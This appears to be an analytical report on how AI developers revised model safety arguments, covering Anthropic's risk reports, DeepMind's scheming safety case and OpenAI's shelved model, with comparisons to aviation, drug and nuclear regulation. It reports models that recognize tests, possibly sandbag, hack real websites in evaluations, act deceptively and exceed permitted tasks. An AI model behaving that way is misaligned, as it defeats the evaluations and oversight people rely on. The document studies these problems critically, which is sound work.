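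The two sides need to agree on what counts as clear evidence that the model's surroundings are real. In the results for Mythos 5, one recent, unmistakable line stopped the attack by its original route, but many weaker signs did not. A developer that tested with only that line could report that its excuse had passed. Users won't normally tell the model that its surroundings are real, so the runs should also include the kind of evidence it would meet in ordinary work.

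Evaluators also need a way to check that the model believed the evidence. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so they may be unable to build a simulation that it accepts as real. If they can't, the experiment can't settle the dispute, and under the safety engineers' rule the bad result would count against the model until the developer found another way to explain it.

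To settle the dispute over the newer Claude models, Anthropic could train two versions of one model, with and without the additional alignment exercises, and measure how well each behaves and how often it recognizes a test. If the version with the exercises behaved better but recognized no more tests than the other, that would support Anthropic's explanation. If it also recognized more tests, AISI's doubt would remain. Comparing only runs in which neither version mentioned a test would help a little, but those runs may differ in other ways, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

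Anthropic and AISI have both arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review their incidents. METR will have the transcripts and can check whether the two organizations described the incidents fairly. But the developer's excuse is a claim about what the model would have done if it had believed something else, and no transcript records that. To test it, outside reviewers would need to rerun the models themselves, giving them different evidence.

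## How AI developers have revised their safety arguments after contrary evidence

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its July incidents after testing it. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how developers responded when tests or critics undermined the safety argument for a whole model. In each case, it matters whether the developer had said beforehand what would count as failure, whether its new argument predicted anything that the old one did not, and what the developer gave up by making the change.

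### Anthropic's survey on automated research

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." Anthropic must then protect the model with strong security and write a case explaining how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model's developers did not intend.

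Anthropic used test scores to show that its earlier models were still some way from the threshold. It set a limit for each test, and a model that scored below the limits clearly couldn't do a researcher's job. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded most of these limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the model's score on one set of research tasks as 0.613, above the limit of 0.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes another result, in which the model, with an experimental setup, made a piece of code run 427 times faster, above the limit of 300.

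Anthropic had meant these limits only to show that a model was below the threshold. A model that can't finish short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but one that can finish them may still be unable to manage weeks of open-ended work. The high scores therefore didn't show that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, but Anthropic no longer had its main evidence that it hadn't. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it was now relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own employees.

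Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through many steps). In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not called it unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote in the *Risk Report* that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

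METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this was not accurate, because one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," which may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The answer choices were a bigger problem, because the lowest probability on the list was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have gotten the same result. Mowshowitz objected that a company can't rule something out just because people think it's less likely than not.

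Anthropic also checked only the answers that counted against its claim, so the follow-up could not have found anyone who misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely." METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. METR also thought the wording might have influenced people, since the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see."

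METR found gaps in the rest of the argument too. It pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example if models did all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably right, but that Anthropic needed to argue for it.

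METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. But in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The core claim was therefore probably true, but Anthropic had not shown it. A regulator deciding in February would not have had the evidence from those months of public use.

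Anthropic had stated a failure condition for its tests, but the survey that replaced them had no obvious one. Mowshowitz asked how many employees would have had to say yes to compel Anthropic to act. Unless a company fixes that number in advance, it can find a reason to discount each yes after seeing it. The survey did identify weaknesses that new tests could measure, such as the model's inability to manage its own work on ambiguous week-long tasks. Anthropic said that it might build longer tasks and that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

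The change did place a burden on Anthropic. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard that AI R&D-4 requires. Anthropic said it did not want compliance to depend on difficult and subjective judgments about capability. It kept the promise for Opus 4.6, which already had the required security. A developer that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can reasonably act as if it has, and the safety engineers would approve. But Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a while.

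By August, Anthropic was less confident about the capability question than in earlier reports. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Axios quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds by then. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new wording on automated research harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should need much better reasons, especially when a release is pending.

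### Anthropic's reports on misalignment

Because of its promise, Anthropic now needed the arguments in its misalignment reports to remain sound even if a model could do a researcher's work. It published the first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. Bowman recalls that the report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The team had found that Opus 4 could already do some frightening things if nobody monitored it, and that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control did not suit current models.

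In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) also set conditions under which the argument would cover later models. It judged that Opus 4.1 met them and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. This is a kind of failure condition, since Anthropic had said when the argument would stop applying and then applied that rule.

Over the next ten months, Anthropic's rating of the risk rose in small steps:

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
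|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic (2026) described the risk as "low" in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 but "very low" in the body. On June 25, it corrected the summary to "very low".

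Throughout these reports, Anthropic argues that a model with dangerous goals would show warning signs because it couldn't hide them well enough, and that people have seen no such signs. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relies on the premise that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. By August, this premise had become the first of eight claims, that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

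How much Anthropic can conclude from a lack of warning signs depends heavily on whether a dangerous model could hide its goals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of models trained this way have dangerous goals. Suppose also that harmless models never leave warning signs, and that a dangerous model that can't hide its goals well has a 2% chance of leaving none. If Anthropic saw no signs, it could put the chance that the model has dangerous goals at about 0.1%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a dangerous model could hide its goals perfectly, the figure rises to about 1.1%.

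Anthropic's evidence for the premise comes from tests of the skills a model would need. According to Mowshowitz, its models did badly at reasoning without writing down the steps, at omitting things from their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the premise is probably true for now, but points out that a model with covert capabilities might recognize these tests and deliberately fail them. In February, Anthropic also had little confidence in a test of how well a model could time rare harmful actions, because the result did not reflect everything Opus 4.6 could do.

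In February, Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software it was using to evaluate that same model. A misaligned model could have tampered with the results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, partly because it thought its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is circular to the extent that it relies on evaluations the model had helped to debug.

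To support the premise that its models had no dangerous goals, Anthropic argued in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because Opus 4.5 had been. Anthropic said this argument held only if the two models were trained similarly, Opus 4.5 was not dramatically less capable, and experience with Opus 4.5 had produced no significant warning signs. It added that it could not use the argument to declare all its future models safe.

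Two months later, Mythos Preview put the second condition in doubt. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases, and said it was giving the argument less weight. It kept the argument because it thought the aspects of training that matter most for alignment were still similar. This is a fair use of a condition stated in advance, though Anthropic left the condition open to interpretation by never saying how large a jump would be "dramatically" too large.

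Anthropic also weakened a claim about the future. On April 7, it wrote that it had "an achievable path" to the faster progress it needed to keep risks low. Three days later, it claimed only a path to "significant improvement," and only on the kinds of failure it had already identified. It noted the revision in a changelog at the front of the document. Popper would have allowed the revision because Anthropic made it openly, but the new claim rules out less than the old one.

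The August report gave stronger reason to doubt the premise. Mowshowitz lists among its disclosures that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, and thinks this happened "quite a lot." Such grading may teach a model to hide what it is doing, as Shah and colleagues warned about training against a monitor. The disclosure is an undercutting defeater, because innocent-looking reasoning from a graded model is weaker evidence that the model has nothing to hide. It doesn't show that any model learned to hide anything. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for reporting this and other mistakes that it did not have to disclose.

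In the same report, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low," citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations," as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'." The Next Web concluded that Anthropic had raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

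That contrast seems too sharp, because the incidents were evidence about how much to trust the argument. In the invented example, someone who is sure of the premise gets 0.1%, and someone who has come to doubt it gets 1.1% from the same reasoning. Anthropic can consistently think that its argument supports "very low" and that the risk is "low," because the argument might be wrong. A developer determined to rescue its case would have kept the old rating. Anthropic also acknowledged, according to Mowshowitz, that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

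But when a company changes only the rating, it predicts nothing new, and nobody can tell what would raise the rating again or lower it. The incidents also pointed to a more specific fault in Anthropic's argument, which assumes that somebody is looking in the right place and will recognize what they see. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found three cases of its models hacking real websites only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through old evaluation runs. The models had written plenty about what they were doing, so Anthropic could be right that its models can't hide their behavior and still miss it.

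In September, Anthropic addressed part of this by adding evaluations to its pre-release testing that directly target the behavior in the incidents, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. This goes further than the new rating, because the next model can fail the new tests. If the model passes, Anthropic will still have to show that it didn't recognize the tests.

The higher rating had few direct drawbacks for Anthropic. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. The label "low" had no automatic consequence that would have discouraged Anthropic from using it, which may have made the admission easier.

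### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for their company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances.
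- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as its results on tests of each ability show.

The safety case is harder to refute because it only needs Gemini to fail "at least one" of the two sets of tests. If Gemini had passed every test of situational awareness, DeepMind could still have relied on the stealth tests. This adds a safety margin if the two sets would miss a dangerous capability for different reasons. The margin is much smaller if Gemini was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, because it could have done so on both.

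*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers, who each worked about one day a week, for a total of four person-months. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a developer to answer every credible doubt. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three countercases arguing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

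They used Bayesian reasoning to weigh the evidence but published ratings in words instead of numbers, because they found the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only "weak confirmation" that the model lacks such stealth in real use, which is the claim that matters. They rated the evidence on situational awareness the same way.

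The reviewers also disputed the first step. DeepMind had argued that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, and that the same should hold for an AI model. The reviewers found no worked examples supporting this argument and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide.

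The CrowdStrike incident is a stronger counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its case, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, but the reviewers cite an estimate that the CrowdStrike incident cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone. One such example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. However, both incidents were accidents, and a company might watch for sabotage more carefully than for mistakes.

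The reviewers' most important criticism regarding falsifiability is that DeepMind should have explained what observed behavior would invalidate the case. Developers are trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine it, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. If a later model passes the awareness tests, DeepMind could rest its case on stealth or decide that "basic" awareness requires more than those tests measure. The reviewers found that the sources DeepMind cited support only the weaker view that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. That leaves "basic" as easy to redefine as "hidden goal" in the earlier example. DeepMind could prevent this by listing now which tests a model would have to pass for the case to fail.

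DeepMind deserves some leniency. It published its argument and tests, listed several defeaters itself, and expected the case to hold only in the near future. It also avoided the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. The reviewers praised all of this and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They judged the case by the standard for a release, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, DeepMind could reasonably leave the failure conditions for later.

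Acting on their criticisms would make DeepMind's case easier to refute. They asked for tighter wording, more realistic evaluations and a description of the system that the case covers. For example, DeepMind wrote that the case applies to "internal deployment," which could mean use by a few research teams or by Google's about 185,000 employees. A narrower definition would make the claim easier to defend, but the case would not cover an employee in the search division who started using the model.

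### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 instead of trying to save its claim that the model was safe. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

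OpenAI could probably have excused the result. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had usually recognized AISI's simulations, so OpenAI could have argued that GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved only because it also recognized that its tests weren't real. That argument might even have been right. By holding the model back, OpenAI accepted the safety engineers' rule that a bad result counts against a release whether the fault lies in the model or in the test.

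OpenAI had taken a similar position in August, when Axios reported that it was slowing the release of its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cybersecurity. In February, Anthropic could no longer cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. It released the model after writing the report that a more capable one would need. Both companies took responsibility for resolving the doubt, but only OpenAI slowed a release because of it.

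The shelving left OpenAI without a planned product in a competitive market, but only briefly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. A company that can train another version within weeks loses less by accepting a failure than one whose next model is a year away.

If OpenAI corrected the fault before quickly releasing the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra should pass the tests its predecessor failed, under the same limits. It should also do better on tests that OpenAI did not use while correcting the fault. If it does better only on the original tests, OpenAI may have trained it to pass them. Outsiders could check this if they had both models' scores and the dates when OpenAI set its limits. Without those, they must rely on the company's assurance that it held both models to the same standard.

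### What outside reviewers could see

METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did. For its review of the argument about automated research, METR received the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of AI progress, and details of the follow-up. For its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

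METR relied on Anthropic for the material it reviewed. It noticed that one answer was missing from the summaries of five conversations, but it couldn't check the tone of the other four from summaries alone. METR was also reviewing Anthropic's argument, not building its own. It could judge the core claim only because it had separately tested Opus 4.6 and could see how the public was using the model.

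Under a nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could check METR's review for sensitive information. Because the two were still trying out the process, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and METR published a critical review without redactions. But even an unused veto can affect what readers should conclude, because if a company might block the harshest reviews, the published ones will be more favorable on average than the ones written. METR's one safeguard was that Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not block them.

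METR also found a good way to record revisions. It published one review of the April 27 version of Anthropic's report and another that accounted for the corrections METR expected. In the first, it classed the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. In the second, it dropped that complaint and one about a missing word, explained why in an appendix, and kept every other significant issue. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic was going to correct its description of the survey, but that the survey's own weaknesses remained. METR (2026) did the same for the sabotage report, reviewing the February 11 version and a revision it received on March 3.

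Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case mostly from public documents. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind lacked the information missing from its paper or had left it out. They spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing information.

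Outsiders who test a model themselves have a different problem, a lack of time. According to Mowshowitz, AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Those mentions are a useful warning, but a regulator can't treat them as a pass or a fail.

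Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, and recommends that it do so next time.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. With such a statement, readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn whether the redactions matter.

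All these reviews came late. METR started its official review of the research argument on March 6, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. The DeepMind reviewers finished in April 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro as its leading model. To influence a release, reviewers would have to start while the developer is still testing the model, when almost none of the evidence is public. They would need the kind of confidential access that METR had, and a developer may again ask for a veto in return.

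## How regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power treat revised arguments

Outside reviewers of AI safety cases have had to rely on companies for access. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants can demand evidence and refuse approval. Companies have brought these regulators revised arguments for decades, and some regulators have accepted weak revisions despite having those powers.

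### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some extreme maneuvers, this made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a single sensor showed that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

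Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major," two levels below "catastrophic." The rating depended on assumptions about pilots, listed in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill, would act immediately, and would follow memorized procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

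Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On a real flight, that reading also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so pilots have to interpret several alarms at once. The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond with what crews did on three flights with the fault. On all three, the crews responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

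Boeing already had a test result that counted against the assumptions. FAA guidance indicates that pilots should recognize and react to a stabilizer moving on its own within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome "catastrophic," according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

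On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own. The directive didn't mention MCAS, the software that had moved the stabilizer on the Lion Air flight, and most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of it. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots saw significantly different signs from those the procedure was written for, and that this slowed their diagnosis.

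The FAA and Boeing had therefore kept the assumption about pilots and added a reminder. Both also intended to change the software, and the FAA called the directive an interim measure, but the aircraft kept flying in the meantime.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that even with the directive, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so it was accepting only the first few months of that risk.

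The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in 10 failed and everything else stayed the same, the forecast would be 154 crashes. Little evidence supported the 1 in 100 figure. Investigators knew of two crews that had faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft, and the second had crashed. A former FAA engineer told The Columbian that FAA pilots gave hugely varying estimates of pilot error for a different risk analysis, and that he settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable.

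On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA had forecast 15.4 crashes over 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly, that is about one crash for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. Between the first 737 MAX crash and this one, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated about 110 years of service, so the forecast implied only about a 1 in 80 chance of a crash in that time. The second crash didn't prove the forecast wrong, but it was a good reason to doubt it.

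The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, and this time it rejected the old assumption. The FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to recover. While reviewing the wider system, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely failure that pilots would have had to correct in time, so Boeing added a monitor to catch it. This revision meets Popper's standard because the new case ruled out failures that the old one had allowed, and the review found one such failure.

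Boeing and the FAA tested the revision with airline crews chosen to represent the pilots who would fly the aircraft. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. When a company helps run a test, the test may be poor even if the regulator asked for the right one.

The official process hadn't exposed the weak assumption earlier. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Congress later had the National Academies of Sciences review the FAA's risk method. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 estimate with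 the reviewers. They recommended independent peer review for such estimates, at least after significant incidents.

The FAA had calculated a risk but had not publicly committed to any result that would make it ground the fleet. The inspector general later recommended that the agency document how it makes such decisions, and HSToday reports that the FAA agreed. As with the Challenger O-rings, officials had treated a failure as something the system could tolerate. The public learned their reasoning only after 346 people had died and investigators had obtained internal records.

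### Aducanumab and lecanemab

Many researchers think that amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, helps cause the disease. The drug company Biogen developed aducanumab to remove amyloid, and ran two large trials with the same design to test whether the drug slowed patients' decline. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

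That analysis used data only up to December 2018. When Biogen added later results, one trial looked positive, with high-dose patients declining 22% less than those on a placebo. In the other trial, high-dose patients declined slightly more than those on the placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had received enough of the drug, partly because a change to the trial rules allowing higher doses came too late for many of them.

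This explanation could well have been true, and Biogen could have tested it by running another trial in which everyone in the treatment group was assigned the high dose from the start. Without that trial, Biogen was choosing between two results after seeing both. In November 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its outside advisers whether it could reasonably treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes.

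In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway, but on different grounds. US law allows "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA used the reduction of amyloid in the brain as its surrogate. Its advisers had not considered this argument, and three of them resigned.

The new argument was much harder to refute with the existing data. Aducanumab was already known to remove amyloid, so it was certain to pass a test based on amyloid removal. The argument now relied on the auxiliary assumption that removing amyloid slows decline. The failed trial was evidence against this, since its patients had lost amyloid without declining more slowly. The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit, but gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results. Biogen dropped the drug and ended the trial in 2024, so it never properly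 tested its explanation about the dose.

Another drug then gave the amyloid assumption some support. In 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai reported on a trial of lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, those who took it declined 27% less than those on a placebo, on a measure the companies had chosen in advance. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. In the same year, the drug company Roche reported that two trials of gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, had failed. Roche noted that the drug had removed less amyloid than expected, which may explain the failure, but this explanation again came after the result.

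Lecanemab makes the FDA's assumption more believable than it was in 2021, but it doesn't show that the FDA had enough evidence then or that aducanumab works. A regulator can correctly refuse a revision that later turns out to be true, just as Jean Stas had good reason to reject Prout's hypothesis in 1860. The fair way to judge the decision is by what the regulator knew at the time and whether its conditions would have exposed a mistake soon enough.

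Refusing a revised argument can also harm patients. Someone with early Alzheimer's may not be able to wait several years for another trial, which is why accelerated approval exists. But those patients would mostly be taking the risk themselves, after talking to a doctor. If an AI developer's revised assumption is wrong, many of the people harmed may never have agreed to use the model.

### When a nuclear plant changes its method

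The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule that deals directly with changes to a safety argument. Each nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures, and the methods its engineers used to show that it is safe. The rule, 10 CFR 50.59, appears in the government's online code of regulations as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It lets the operator make some changes without asking, but requires prior approval for others, such as those that would:

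- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident is likely to happen, or in its consequences;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The last condition applies even if the plant itself doesn't change. An operator departs from a method by switching to one the NRC hasn't approved for that use. Changing any element of the existing method is also a departure, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same." Conservative results are closer to the limit, so they make the plant look less safe than before.

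Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers designed a reactor's containment building to withstand 60 pounds per square inch, and that their method predicts a peak pressure of 55 in the worst accident. They then change one part of the calculation, such as how quickly steam condenses. If the new peak is 57, they can use the new calculation without the NRC's approval. If it is 45, they need approval first, even though the lower figure may be more accurate, because they could use the extra margin to justify changes that the old calculation would not have allowed.

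This avoids a difficulty that recurs throughout the dispute over rescues, because the NRC only has to compare the two results and doesn't have to know why the operator wants the change. In one respect the rule is stricter about methods than about equipment, since it allows minimal increases in the risk of an accident but has no similar allowance for a departure from a method. According to the NRC, its advisory committee worried about this when the NRC was drafting the condition in 1999 and asked it to permit "a minimal departure," but the final rule doesn't include those words.

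The rule also covers assumptions about how operators act and how quickly they respond, which it counts as part of the plant's procedures if the safety report describes them. A company that wanted to assume its staff would react faster would therefore have to check the change against the rule's conditions. For each change it makes without NRC approval, the company must record why approval wasn't needed, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

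The operator makes the first judgment about whether it needs approval, so the rule depends on a shared understanding of what counts as a departure. In a draft guide, the NRC warned that "potentially misleading statements" in industry guidance could lead plants to misinterpret the definition. Newer regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, include a similar condition and also require approval for a change to the agreed measure of overall risk or its target.

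Under a rule like this, the AI developer in the earlier example could not raise its limit from 5 flags to 50 without the regulator's approval, or switch to a deception probe the regulator hadn't approved. It could adjust its existing probe without approval if the adjusted version flagged the same transcripts and a few more, but not if the adjustment removed any flags.

### Checking medical trials against their plans

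The nuclear rule works because the safety report records the old method. Medical trials have a similar record. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to list in a public register the outcomes they will measure to see whether the treatment works. The main outcome is called primary, and the rest are called secondary.

Without a record of the outcomes a trial planned to measure, researchers can measure many and report only the ones that came out well. The trials in *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) had planned an average of about 12 secondary outcomes each. If a treatment does nothing, and each of 12 independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

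The COMPare team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan from before the trial started. In 58 trials, the team found discrepancies that the researchers hadn't declared. The researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and only 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

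Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article openly declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. They added two outcomes to their own study and declared the change. Readers of the 58 articles couldn't see all the changes, but this doesn't mean the trials were wrong, because Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess motives or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions.

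The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and no other journal corrected any trial's outcomes. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to declare changes to outcomes. But the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply, and that interested readers could compare the article with the plan, which had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* also said they lacked space for every planned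 outcome, although articles in the sample had added more than five unplanned ones on average.

Editors at *Annals* raised the stronger objection that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that advance planning "is not an altar at which to worship." That is true, but the guidelines already let researchers change a bad plan as long as they say so and give their reasons.

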